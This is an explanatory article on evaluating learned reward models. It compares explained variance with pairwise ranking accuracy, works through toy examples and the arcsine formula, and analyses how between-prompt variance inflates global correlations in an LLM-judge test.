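# Explained variance and ranking accuracy in learned reward models

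## What do explained variance and ranking accuracy measure?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number meant to track the quality of the response. The prompt is the text a user gives to a language model, such as a question or an article to summarise, and the response is the text the model returns. Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small final layer to a language model, which converts the network's internal representation of the prompt and response into a score. They can then score as many responses as they need without asking people to judge each one.

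Developers use the scores in several ways. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n responses to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. In data filtering, they score a large pool of responses to many prompts, keep perhaps the top 30 percent, and train a later model on those. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that filtering compares responses to different prompts, which best-of-n never does.

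Reward models learn from two kinds of human data. A scalar rating is a number that a person gives to a single response. In HelpSteer, a public dataset, raters scored helpfulness from 0 to 4. Training a model to predict such numbers, usually by minimising squared error, is called pointwise regression. A preference pair records only which of two responses to the same prompt a person liked better. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, produces many such pairs. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds a benchmark partly on 16,038 of its votes. Two unequal ratings under the same prompt can always be converted into a preference pair, but a pair can't be converted back into ratings, because a vote for one answer over another doesn't show whether both were excellent or both were useless.

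This difference in data also affects how researchers evaluate the models. Explained variance requires ratings because it measures how close the scores come to them, while ranking accuracy requires only an order and can be computed from either kind of data. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, observes that benchmarks for reward models mostly test whether a model picks the better output, while the older research on automatic evaluation metrics for translation and summarisation uses continuous scores. Papers in the two fields seldom cite each other.

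### Explained variance

Write hᵢ for the human rating of response i, sᵢ for the model's score, and h̄ for the average rating over all the test responses. Then

R² = 1 − Σ(hᵢ − sᵢ)² / Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²

The upper sum is the model's squared prediction error. The lower sum is the squared error from guessing the average rating every time. R-squared is therefore 1 when every score equals its rating and 0 when the model does no better than guessing the average. It has no lower bound, and it is negative when the model does worse than guessing the average, for example because all its scores are far too high.

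Many papers use "R²" to label a different quantity, the square of the Pearson correlation r between scores and ratings. This squared correlation always lies between 0 and 1, and it equals the R² that the scores would reach after the best straight-line rescaling on the test data itself. It doesn't depend on the offset or scale of the scores. It also doesn't depend on the sign of r, so a model with r = −1, whose scores fall in a straight line as ratings rise, would have a perfect squared correlation. Checking r before squaring it would reveal this problem.

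Expanding the squared error shows how the two are related. With s̄ for the average score and σₛ and σₕ for the standard deviations of scores and ratings,

R² = r² − (r − σₛ/σₕ)² − ((s̄ − h̄)/σₕ)²

The first subtracted term penalizes a wrong scale, and the second penalizes a wrong offset. Neither term can be negative, so R-squared never exceeds the squared correlation on the same responses.

The penalties can be large enough to change which model looks best. In *Generalizability of polygenic prediction models*, Staerk, Klinkhammer and colleagues (2024) compared definitions of R-squared in genetics, where researchers predict traits from DNA. They tested three methods for predicting body-mass index on people of European ancestry, like those in the training data. The method called PRScs ranked first by error-based R-squared (0.048, against 0.036 and 0.022) but last by squared correlation (0.055,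 against 0.099 and 0.070). They advise stating which definition a reported figure follows. They also distinguish two versions of error-based R-squared, which use the average of either the training data or the test data as the constant guess. The formula above uses the test average.

Explained variance is also easy to confuse with reward variance, which Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* as the spread of a reward model's scores over the responses that a given language model is likely to produce for a prompt. Reward variance doesn't depend on human ratings. Multiplying every score by 10 increases it a hundredfold but doesn't change the squared correlation. The paper proves that a reward model with very low reward variance makes reinforcement learning slow even if it orders every pair of responses correctly.

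### Getting the order right

Pair accuracy is the share of response pairs that the reward model's scores put in the same order as the ratings. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt with different ratings. Random guessing gives 50 percent. Pair accuracy ignores the size of the gap in both ratings and scores, so a pair rated 4 and 0 counts as much as a pair rated 3 and 2, and a correctly ordered pair counts the same whether its scores differ by 0.01 or by 10.

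The rule for handling ties can change pair accuracy a lot, so an accuracy reported without its tie rule is hard to interpret, at least when the scores are round numbers. Pairs that the human rater left tied are normally dropped, as in the benchmark by Frick and colleagues. When the reward model gives equal scores to a pair the rater did not tie, the formal definition in Razin and colleagues counts a mistake, while Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, count half a mistake. Such pairs can also be left out. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used the language model GPT-5 as a reward model to score responses from 0 to 100. It gave only about twenty distinct scores, and two thirds of the pairs were tied. It agreed with the reference labels on 67.6 percent of pairs when ties were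 left out, but on 55.2 percent when each tie was counted as a coin toss.

Statisticians often report Kendall's tau instead. Let C be the number of pairs that scores and ratings put in the same order and D the number that they put in opposite orders. Without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

and since pair accuracy is C / (C + D),

accuracy = (1 + τ) / 2

A tau of 0 therefore corresponds to a pair accuracy of 50 percent, and a tau of 0.5 to 75 percent. This conversion doesn't hold when there are ties. The usual variant, tau-b, keeps C − D as the numerator but divides it by the geometric mean of the number of pairs untied in the ratings and the number untied in the scores. Landesberg reports an average tau-b of 0.26 within prompts. The formula would convert that to 63 percent, which matches neither of the two accuracies above.

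Someone who uses best-of-n cares about one response only, the one that comes out on top. The plainest measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of prompts for which the highest score falls on the best response. *RMGAP* (2026), a recent benchmark, reports a measure of this kind under the name best-of-N accuracy and describes it as stricter than pair accuracy, since a single error can fail the whole prompt. Top-1 accuracy ignores how much a wrong choice costs, however. Recovery takes the cost into account:

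recovery = (quality of the selected response − quality of a random one) / (quality of the best response − quality of a random one)

with each quality averaged over prompts. Perfect selection gives 100 percent and random selection 0. Selection that does worse than chance gives a negative number.

Recovery and pair accuracy can differ widely even with only a few responses. In Landesberg's example, four candidates have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, so a random choice is worth about 0.74 on average. A reward model that swaps the top two and gets everything else right orders five of the six pairs correctly, an accuracy of 83 percent, but it selects the response worth 0.70, so its recovery is about −27 percent. A model that puts the best response first and the other three in reverse order gets half the pairs wrong but has a recovery of 100 percent. Sriraman and Block show that, in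 general, a small error rate on pairs does not guarantee that the selected response comes close to the best achievable true reward, because a pairwise measure does not capture how much better one response is than another.

### What preference pairs leave open

Most reward models learn from preference pairs, by way of the Bradley–Terry model. It turns the scores s₁ and s₂ of two responses into a probability that a person prefers the first:

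P(first preferred) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the response the rater chose.

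Adding a constant c to both scores multiplies each exponential by exp(c), which cancels, so the probability doesn't change. Lambert states this in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as the rule that only differences in scores matter. The constant can differ between prompts because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A model could score all responses to a chemistry question 50 points higher than all responses to a request for a poem without fitting this kind of preference data any worse.

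As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note, adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not affect pair accuracy or best-of-n, because every comparison and choice within that prompt stays the same. This shift can change R-squared, and also the squared correlation when it is computed over many prompts at once.

In a Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds that one is preferred to the other. There is no reason for one unit of log-odds to match one step on a 0-to-4 rating scale, so an R-squared between the model's raw scores and human ratings would be close to meaningless. Fitting a straight line from scores to ratings corrects the unit and the overall offset, but not offsets that vary from prompt to prompt.

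### Six responses by hand

The table has two prompts with three rated responses each, and the scores of three invented reward models.

| Prompt | Response | Human rating | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 4 | 2.9 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | b | 3 | 3.0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | c | 2 | 3.1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | d | 2 | 0.9 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | e | 1 | 1.0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | f | 0 | 1.1 | 2 | 2 |
| | **R-squared** | | 0.52 | −1.40 | −1.40 |
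| | **Squared correlation** | | 0.52 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| | **Pair accuracy** | | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The average rating is 2. The ratings deviate from it by 2, 1, 0, 0, −1 and −2. The squares of these deviations add up to 10, which is the denominator in R-squared for all three models.

Model A misses the ratings by 1.1, 0 and −1.1 under each prompt. The squared errors add up to 4 × 1.21 = 4.84, so R-squared is 1 − 4.84/10, or 0.516. The products of each rating's deviation and the matching score's deviation add up to 5.6, and the squared deviations of the scores add up to 6.04, so the squared correlation is 5.6² / (10 × 6.04), or 0.519. Each prompt has three pairs to order, and Model A gets all six backwards. It would also select the worst response both times, for a recovery of −100 percent. It explains about half the variance only because it correctly scores the responses to the first prompt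 higher, on average, than those to the second.

Model B's scores are the human ratings minus 2 under the first prompt and plus 2 under the second. Every error has size 2, so the squared errors add up to 24 and R-squared is 1 − 24/10 = −1.4. The products of the deviations add up to −2, so r is −0.2 and its square is 0.04. All six pairs are still in the right order, so recovery is 100 percent. In Bradley–Terry training, Model B would have the same loss as a model that reproduced the ratings exactly.

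Model C adds 2 to every rating. Its R-squared is also −1.4, for the same reason, but its squared correlation is 1 because subtracting 2 from each prediction would make it perfect. R-squared alone cannot tell Models B and C apart, even though no linear correction would fix Model B.

The numbers in the table are deliberately extreme, and a real reward model that ordered every pair backwards would be unusual. But in general, neither measure determines the other. Sriraman and Block observe that a reward model with no pairwise error can have any squared error, because multiplying its scores by a constant changes the squared error but not the ranking. Milder versions of Model A occur in practice. The judge that Landesberg tested had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels over 5,000 prompts, which is a squared correlation of 0.22. With four candidates per prompt, it recovered 21 percent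 of the gain from perfect selection.

If R-squared is exactly 1, every score equals its rating, so the scores and ratings put the responses in the same order. Reported values are far below 1. If a report gives only an R-squared of 0.5 for a reward model, what can a reader infer about how well the model ranks responses?

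## How much ranking accuracy does a given R-squared imply?

If scores and ratings follow a joint normal distribution, an R-squared of 0.5 means that the reward model orders at least 75 percent of pairs correctly. Without that assumption, the same R-squared is compatible with any pair accuracy from close to 0 up to 100 percent. Both facts are easiest to derive for a large pool of responses to a single prompt, because there are no differences between prompts to account for.

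### The arcsine formula

Draw two responses at random from the pool. Let Δh be the difference between their ratings and Δs the difference between their scores. The scores rank the pair correctly when Δh and Δs have the same sign.

Suppose that scores and ratings are jointly normal with correlation r. Then Δh and Δs are also jointly normal, with mean zero and the same correlation r, because subtracting one independent draw from another doubles both variances and the covariance. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation doesn't change its sign. After that step,

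Δs = r·Δh + √(1 − r²)·z

where z is a standard normal variable independent of Δh.

Now plot Δh on the horizontal axis and z on the vertical axis. The cloud of points is perfectly round, so the chance of landing in a wedge with its tip at the centre is the wedge's angle divided by 360 degrees. Δh is positive in the right half of the plot. Δs is positive on one side of a straight line through the centre. When r is 0 that line is horizontal, and the two regions overlap in a quarter of the plot. As r grows the line tilts, and the overlap widens to 90 degrees plus arcsin(r). An equal wedge on the opposite side contains the pairs for which both differences are negative. Adding the two wedges and dividing by the full circle gives, with angles in radians,

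pair accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Statisticians usually call the result for a single wedge Sheppard's theorem, although Stieltjes published it earlier, as Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010) note in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*. In *Parameters behind "nonparametric" statistics*, Newson (2002) calls the version for Kendall's tau, r = sin(πτ/2), Greiner's relation. Substituting τ = 2 × accuracy − 1 gives the formula above. Psychologists know this formula from Dunlap (1994), who proposed it in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations* as a way to express a correlation as a probability. In his example, which Wuensch (2015) retells in the teaching note *CL*, the heights of fathers and sons had a correlation of 0.40. If one father is taller than another, his son has a 63 percent chance of being taller than the other father's son.

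| Squared correlation | Correlation | Kendall's tau | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 83% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 90% |

Accuracy rises fastest when the squared correlation is near 0 or 1. A squared correlation of only 0.01 already gives 53 percent accuracy. Near 1, the share of misordered pairs is roughly √(1 − r²)/π, so halving the mistakes requires cutting the unexplained variance to a quarter. Raising accuracy from 90 to 95 percent requires a squared correlation of about 0.975, and reaching 99 percent requires 0.999.

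The table also gives a lower limit on accuracy for a given positive R-squared, because R-squared never exceeds the squared correlation and is positive only if the correlation is positive. A jointly normal model with an R-squared of 0.5 therefore has an accuracy of at least 75 percent.

The 75 percent figure is an average over easy and hard pairs. Under the same assumptions, when two ratings differ by g standard deviations, the probability that the model ranks them correctly is Φ(g·r/√(2(1 − r²))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a squared correlation of 0.5, this gives 64 percent at half a standard deviation, 76 percent at one and 92 percent at two. The same reward model will therefore have lower accuracy on a test set that contains mostly close pairs.

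Measured accuracies don't always follow this curve. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trains a model to predict rewards from camera images of a task and reports its pair accuracy by the size of the true reward difference. Accuracy exceeds 80 percent for differences between 0.06 and 0.7 but falls for larger ones, where the normal model would predict near-perfect accuracy. The paper attributes the fall to the expert policies that generated some of the data, because they switch to random actions after solving the task.

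### How far the formula reaches

The derivation needs a round cloud, which distributions other than the normal can also provide. The formula holds for every elliptical distribution, meaning one whose contours of equal density are ellipses of the same shape. Some of these distributions produce extreme values far more often than the normal does. *ROCKET* (2015), a paper on graphical models, credits the result to Lindskog and colleagues (2003).

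Newson expects the relation, or something close to it, to hold for a wide range of other continuous distributions. In one of his cases, the score is a hidden quantity U and the rating is U + V, where V is an independent draw from the same distribution as U. The squared correlation is 0.5. For a random pair, the rating difference has the same sign as the difference in U or the difference in V, whichever is larger in size. Half the time the difference in U is larger, and the score orders the pair correctly. Otherwise, the score has a 50 percent chance of ordering the pair correctly. The accuracy is therefore exactly 75 percent, as in the table, whatever the shape of the common distribution.

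Human ratings on a 0-to-4 scale take only five values, so they can't be normally distributed. The arcsine formula can underestimate accuracy when ratings are coarse, because many of the hardest pairs become ties and are excluded. Suppose that scores and an underlying quality are jointly normal with a squared correlation of 0.5, but raters record only whether quality is above or below average. The squared correlation between scores and these two-valued ratings is 0.32, for which the arcsine formula gives an accuracy of 69 percent. The true accuracy on untied pairs is 83 percent. This figure follows from a version of Sheppard's theorem for three variables, which Xu and colleagues also state. Here the theorem gives an accuracy of 1/2 + (2/π)·arcsin(r/√2), where r is the correlation between scores and underlying quality.

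### High R-squared with the wrong order, and the reverse

Outside these families the formula can fail badly. Suppose four responses have ratings 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 10, and a reward model scores them 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 10. The squared errors add up to 0.08 and the squared deviations of the ratings from their average add up to 73.5, so R-squared is 0.999 and the arcsine formula gives 99 percent accuracy. But the model orders the three poor responses backwards, so it ranks only the three pairs that include the excellent response correctly, out of six pairs in total, and its actual accuracy is 50 percent.

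More responses make the failure worse. If 99 poor responses have true scores spaced evenly between 0 and 0.2, and the model assigns them those scores in reverse order but correctly scores one excellent response at 10, R-squared is still 0.986. The model correctly orders only 99 of the 4,950 pairs, those that include the excellent response, so its ranking accuracy is 2 percent.

Xu and colleagues analyse a less contrived version. They mix a normal population with a small share ε of outliers, which have their own correlation and a very large spread. The expected Pearson correlation approaches that of the outliers as their spread grows, however small ε is. Kendall's tau barely changes, because only about 2ε of pairs include an outlier. If 1 percent of responses are outliers with almost perfectly correlated scores and ratings, and the scores of the other 99 percent are pure noise, the squared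 correlation approaches 1 while pair accuracy stays near 51 percent.

Outliers aren't necessary either. Sriraman and Block construct a case in which a language model gives an excellent response with probability p and otherwise a poor one, with the poor responses differing only slightly in quality. The reward model randomly adds or subtracts a fixed amount that is tiny next to the gap between excellent and poor but larger than the gaps among the poor responses. Two poor responses get opposite errors half the time, and those errors reverse their order half the time, so the model misorders a quarter of such pairs. With p at 10 percent, the top reward at 1 and an error size of 0.01, R-squared is about 0.999 and the model misorders about a fifth of all pairs. Shrinking the error and the gaps among the poor responses together brings R-squared arbitrarily close to 1 without improving the order.

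These examples all exploit a difference in how the two measures weight pairs. The variance of the ratings equals half the average squared difference between two random ratings, so explaining variance means getting the large differences right. Xu and colleagues make the comparison exact with a general coefficient due to the statistician H. E. Daniels:

Γ = Σ aᵢⱼbᵢⱼ / √(Σ aᵢⱼ² · Σ bᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over pairs of responses. If aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ are the differences in score and rating within a pair, Γ is the Pearson correlation. If they are only the signs of those differences, Γ is Kendall's tau. In the example with four responses, the three backward pairs hold half of the signs but only 0.02 percent of the squared rating differences.

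A model can also rank every response correctly and have a terrible R-squared. Suppose the ratings are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the scores are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 1,000. All ten pairs are in the right order, but the last score misses its rating by 996, and R-squared is about −99,000. Even the best straight-line correction only raises R-squared to the squared correlation, 0.51, for which the arcsine formula would predict an accuracy of 75 percent. The squared correlation can be much lower with more responses. If n ratings are evenly spaced and the top score is far above all the others, it approaches 3/(n + 1), which is about 0.03 for a hundred responses in perfect order. Newson warns that a predictor with a perfect but curved relationship to the outcome can have a lower Pearson correlation than a less useful one with a roughly straight relationship.

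### A guarantee for large gaps

A high R-squared limits how often a model can reverse pairs with large differences in ratings, whatever the shape of the distributions. The model has to make large errors to reverse such a pair, and large errors lower R-squared.

Let eᵢ = sᵢ − hᵢ be the error on response i. Take a pair in which response 1 has the higher rating by at least d but a score no higher than that of response 2. Then e₂ must exceed e₁ by at least d, since nothing else could close the gap. If the errors on the two responses are independent draws with variance σₑ², their difference has mean zero and variance 2σₑ². Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability that a quantity with mean zero ends up d or more away from zero to its variance divided by d². Therefore

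P(the ratings differ by at least d and the scores misorder the pair) ≤ 2σₑ² / d²

The errors may depend on the ratings. A constant offset in the scores doesn't matter because it cancels in e₂ − e₁. The two errors are independent when the responses are random draws from a large pool. They may not be when benchmark designers choose the pairs deliberately, for example by matching a good answer with a worse one they wrote to look better.

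The error variance is at most (1 − R²) times the variance of the ratings. With an R-squared of 0.9, at most 2 × 0.1 / 1², or 20 percent, of all pairs can have ratings that differ by at least one standard deviation and still be ranked in the wrong order. For a difference of at least two standard deviations, the limit is 2 × 0.1 / 2², or 5 percent.

These are shares of all pairs, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks. If the ratings are normal, about 48 percent of pairs differ by at least one standard deviation, so a limit of 20 percent would allow a model to misorder 42 percent of those. If the scores and ratings are jointly normal, the true figure is about one pair in a thousand. The limit is much higher because Chebyshev's inequality has to hold for any distribution of errors, including the worst possible one.

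At an R-squared of 0.5, the bound is 100 percent for a gap of one standard deviation and 25 percent for a gap of two. With normal ratings, only 16 percent of pairs differ by at least two standard deviations, so neither bound rules anything out. For such ratings, the bound rules out nothing at any gap until R-squared passes about 0.67. At an R-squared of 0.5, a reader who doesn't trust the normal model therefore can't use this bound to rule out a bad ranking.

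The bound also leaves out pairs rated less than d apart, but on a whole-number scale every untied pair differs by at least 1, so setting d to 1 covers them all. In a small pool, a high enough R-squared even guarantees perfect order. To reverse or tie two responses rated one step apart, the two errors must add up to at least 1 in size, and their total squared error is smallest, at 0.5, when each error is one half. For five responses rated 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, whose squared deviations add up to 10, any R-squared above 0.95 therefore means that all ten pairs are in the right order. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses a similar argument in a proof about ordered class labels, where the misordering with the smallest squared error swaps two neighbours, so a strict enough limit on squared error excludes every misordering. The limit quickly becomes impractical as the pool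 grows. With ten responses rated 1 to 10, R-squared would have to exceed 0.994.

### Stretching the scale

A function is strictly increasing if a larger input always gives a larger output. Applying such a function to every score doesn't change which of two responses scores higher, so pair accuracy, Kendall's tau and the response chosen by best-of-n stay the same. R-squared can change, because it depends on the distances between scores, and a curved function changes those distances.

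The effect can be large even for ordinary distributions. Suppose that scores and ratings are jointly normal with a squared correlation of 0.5, and that the scores have a standard deviation of 1. Replacing each score by its exponential lowers the squared correlation to 0.29, or to 0.04 if the scores have a standard deviation of 2. Pair accuracy stays at 75 percent in all three cases, but the arcsine formula would give 56 percent for a squared correlation of 0.04.

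The formula still holds in such cases if r is the correlation on the scale where both variables are normal. That scale is usually unknown, but we don't need to find it. *Dependence in elliptical partial correlation graphs* (2020) points out that Kendall's tau is the same on every scale, so one can compute it from the raw data and convert it to that correlation with sin(πτ/2). In Newson's example, two lecturers mark the same exam scripts, and a tau of 0.70 between their marks corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.89 on a scale where both sets of marks are normal.

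Developers can also fit an increasing curve from scores to ratings before computing R-squared. In the example with a score of 1,000, a curve that maps the five scores to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 raises R-squared from −99,000 to 1. No increasing curve can correct a wrong ranking, even when R-squared is high. For the four responses with scores 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 10, the best non-decreasing curve, which isotonic regression finds, maps the three low scores to 0.1. R-squared rises from 0.9989 to 0.9997, and the three backward pairs become ties.

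### Measuring error by comparisons

When people supply only comparisons, the distances between ratings aren't observable at all. Sriraman and Block argue that researchers should then measure a reward model's error by comparisons too. Their measure, pairwise win-rate error, uses an outcome φ for each ordered pair of responses: 1 if the first has the higher value, 1/2 if the two are equal and 0 if the first has the lower value. Computing φ once from the scores and once from the true rewards gives

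pairwise win-rate error = average of |φ(scores) − φ(true rewards)|

over pairs of independent responses from the language model. A reversed pair adds 1, and a pair with a tie on one side only adds 1/2. Without ties, the error is 1 minus pair accuracy, which for jointly normal variables is arccos(r)/π. With ties the two can diverge, because pair accuracy drops the pairs that are tied in the true ratings, while this measure counts half a mistake when the scores separate them.

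Sriraman and Block argue that because best-of-n ignores the scale of the scores, a measure of error for best-of-n should ignore it too, which squared error doesn't. They also question whether squared error has a clear meaning when the only evidence about quality is which response people prefer. Many different reward functions fit that evidence equally well, and Sriraman and Block doubt that any one of them should be called the true reward. The Bradley–Terry model does assign distances between rewards, but only by assuming a logistic link between distance and the probability of preference.

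Even if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, large score gaps are hard to estimate from comparisons. At a true score gap of 5, about one rater in 150 would prefer the worse response, and at a gap of 10, about one in 22,000 would. Distinguishing these gaps takes hundreds of votes, while a handful is enough to identify the better response. Sriraman and Block note that the number of comparisons needed to learn the reward function grows exponentially with the largest reward. They conclude that with limited data, pairwise error may be much smaller than squared error, and they base a guarantee for best-of-n on pairwise error.

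*Rewarding DINO* is an example of the same choice in robotics. The task environments provide exact rewards for comparison, but the paper's model doesn't learn to reproduce their values, so the evaluation starts with pair accuracy instead of numerical error.

Pairwise error ignores the distances between rewards. Sriraman and Block prove that when rewards have no upper limit, the loss of expected reward can be arbitrarily large however small the pairwise error is. Earlier work by Huang and colleagues showed that squared error does limit this loss. Squared error therefore has an advantage when the ratings are reliable as numbers and the size of a mistake matters.

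*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes a related objection to plain ranking accuracy, which is that it treats all wrong orderings as equally harmful. The paper studies policy gradient methods, which train a language model by gradually making high-scoring responses more probable, and finds that some wrong orderings are harmless to this training and others help it. It proposes versions of ranking accuracy that weight each mistake by its expected harm. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these versions usually correlated better than the standard measure with the trained language model's performance, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

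## How does splitting variance between prompts and responses change the answer?

So far, all the responses in a pool have answered the same prompt. Real test sets contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, and papers often compute one R-squared or correlation over all of them. Almost any language model responds well to some prompts, such as a request for the capital of France, and nearly all respond poorly to others. A reward model can explain much of the variance in ratings by recognising which prompts are easy and which are hard, even if it can't tell a good response from a bad one to the same prompt.

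### Two kinds of variance

Write hₓᵢ for the rating of response i to prompt x. One-way analysis of variance splits each rating into three parts:

hₓᵢ = μ + aₓ + wₓᵢ

Here μ is the average of all ratings. The prompt effect aₓ is the average rating under prompt x minus μ. The response deviation wₓᵢ is the rating minus its prompt's average. The deviations under each prompt add up to zero, so the cross terms vanish when we square both sides and add over all responses:

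Σ(hₓᵢ − μ)² = Σaₓ² + Σwₓᵢ²

Dividing both terms on the right by the total gives the between-prompt share B and the within-prompt share W, which add up to 1. In the earlier table of six responses, the two prompts have average ratings of 3 and 1, so each of the six squared prompt effects is 1 and their sum is 6. The squared deviations add up to 4, which makes the total 10, so B is 0.6 and W is 0.4.

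The reward model's errors split in the same way. Let eₓᵢ be the score minus the rating, and ēₓ the average error under prompt x. Then

between-prompt R² = 1 − Σēₓ² / Σaₓ²

within-prompt R² = 1 − Σ(eₓᵢ − ēₓ)² / Σwₓᵢ²

and the total is their average, weighted by the variance shares of the ratings:

total R² = B × between-prompt R² + W × within-prompt R²

Model A, which ordered every pair backwards, has a between-prompt R-squared of 1 and a within-prompt R-squared of −0.21, so its total R-squared is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.21) = 0.516. Model B, which ordered every pair correctly, has a between-prompt R-squared of −3 and a within-prompt R-squared of 1, so its total is −1.4.

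Only the within-prompt part bears on the order of responses to one prompt, because a constant added to all the scores under a prompt changes only the between-prompt part. If every prompt has the same number of responses, we can even compute within-prompt R-squared from differences alone:

within-prompt R² = 1 − Σ(Δh − Δs)² / Σ(Δh)²

where the sums run over all pairs of responses to the same prompt. Pair accuracy uses the signs of the same differences. The arcsine formula therefore applies to within-prompt R-squared, provided that the deviations of scores and ratings are jointly normal with the same spread and correlation under every prompt.

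### What a total R-squared guarantees

Between-prompt R-squared can't exceed 1. Putting 1 in its place shows that total R² is at most B + W × within-prompt R². Since B is 1 − W, rearranging gives

within-prompt R² ≥ 1 − (1 − total R²) / W

The bound describes the worst case, in which the model predicts every prompt average perfectly and all its errors are about which response is better. The table shows the lowest possible within-prompt R-squared for several totals.

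| Within-prompt share W | Total R² = 0.50 | Total R² = 0.70 | Total R² = 0.81 | Total R² = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 0.19 | −1.63 | −0.58 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

The last row uses the within-prompt share from the largest experiment described below. At that share, a total R-squared of 0.81 doesn't guarantee any useful ranking, because a model can reach it by giving every response its prompt's average rating, which ties every pair. Moving each score away from the response's true rating by a tenth of the response's deviation from that average reverses every pair and lowers the total only to 0.77. A total of 0.90 guarantees a within-prompt R-squared of about 0.47, which corresponds to an accuracy of at least 74 percent under the normal model.

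The guarantee works in only one direction. A low total R-squared doesn't imply a low within-prompt R-squared, as Model B shows, because between-prompt R-squared has no lower limit.

A correlation over all prompts splits slightly differently, because the scores have variance shares of their own. Let r_B be the correlation between the prompt averages of scores and ratings, and r_W the correlation between their deviations. The covariance is the sum of a between-prompt and a within-prompt covariance, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

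r = √(B_s × B_h) × r_B + √(W_s × W_h) × r_W

with the subscript s for the shares of the scores and h for those of the ratings.

### A test on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg measured all of these quantities in the test mentioned earlier, on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four responses. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, with identical instructions. A third came from the same model with different instructions, and the fourth came from the larger Llama 405B. The reward model was a judge, a general language model given written instructions for scoring responses. It scored each response from 0 to 100 without seeing the other three.

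Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the reference labels. The correlation between scores and labels was 0.47 over all responses but only 0.27 within prompts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.30. On average, a response labelled 10 points above its prompt's average label scored only 1.8 points above its prompt's average score. The judge picked the best response for 31.6 percent of prompts, compared with about 25 percent expected from random choice. Its recovery was 21 percent, with an interval of 18.9 to 23.3 percent.

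In the formula for r, the within-prompt part has a weight of √(0.26 × 0.19), or 0.22. Multiplying this by 0.27 gives 0.06, about an eighth of the total of 0.47. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts have better responses on average.

We can go further and replace each score with the judge's average score for that prompt. This removes all information about which response is better, so recovery falls to zero. The covariance with the labels loses only its within-prompt part, while the standard deviation of the scores shrinks to √0.74 of its previous value. The correlation becomes 0.41/√0.74, or 0.48, which is slightly higher than before. Selecting judges by global correlation would therefore slightly favor the averaged scores, even though they can't distinguish between responses to the same prompt.

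Landesberg also states that, in general, any global correlation r between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery from 0 to 100 percent, because the variance shares and the within-prompt correlation can change while r stays fixed.

The within-prompt correlation, r_W, is more informative. If scores and ratings are jointly normal within each prompt and have no ties, recovery equals r_W for any number of candidates. When both are measured in standard deviations from the prompt's average, a response with score s has an expected rating of r_W × s, so the highest-scoring response has an expected rating of r_W times the expected highest score. Scores and ratings have the same distribution in these units, so the expected highest score equals the expected highest rating, which perfect selection would achieve. For the judge in this test, the formula predicts a recovery of 27 percent, six percentage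 points above the actual figure. Ties are one likely reason for the difference.

### Whose labels, and which judge?

The reference labels are scores from GPT-5, not human ratings. GPT-5 scored each response once, from 0 to 100. Landesberg took the scores from an evaluation pipeline that Landesberg and Narayan (2025) had built in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, using the same kinds of responses and the same source of prompts. The 81 percent and the 0.27 therefore describe agreement with another language model.

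The two papers also name different judges. Landesberg's later paper names GPT-5, in the same version that produced the labels, and gives its temperature setting as 0. Landesberg and Narayan name GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model, and report that this setting was unavailable for GPT-5. Two side tests in the later paper also fit GPT-4.1-nano better. In a trial with 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8 percent from single scores, almost four times the main result. GPT-4.1-nano, tested against labels from the newer GPT-5.2, had correlations of 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, close to the main figures, although its recovery was only 2 percent. The main judge was probably GPT-4.1-nano, unless Landesberg rescored the responses. The arithmetic above is the same in either case, but the 21 percent is weak evidence about how well GPT-5 chooses.

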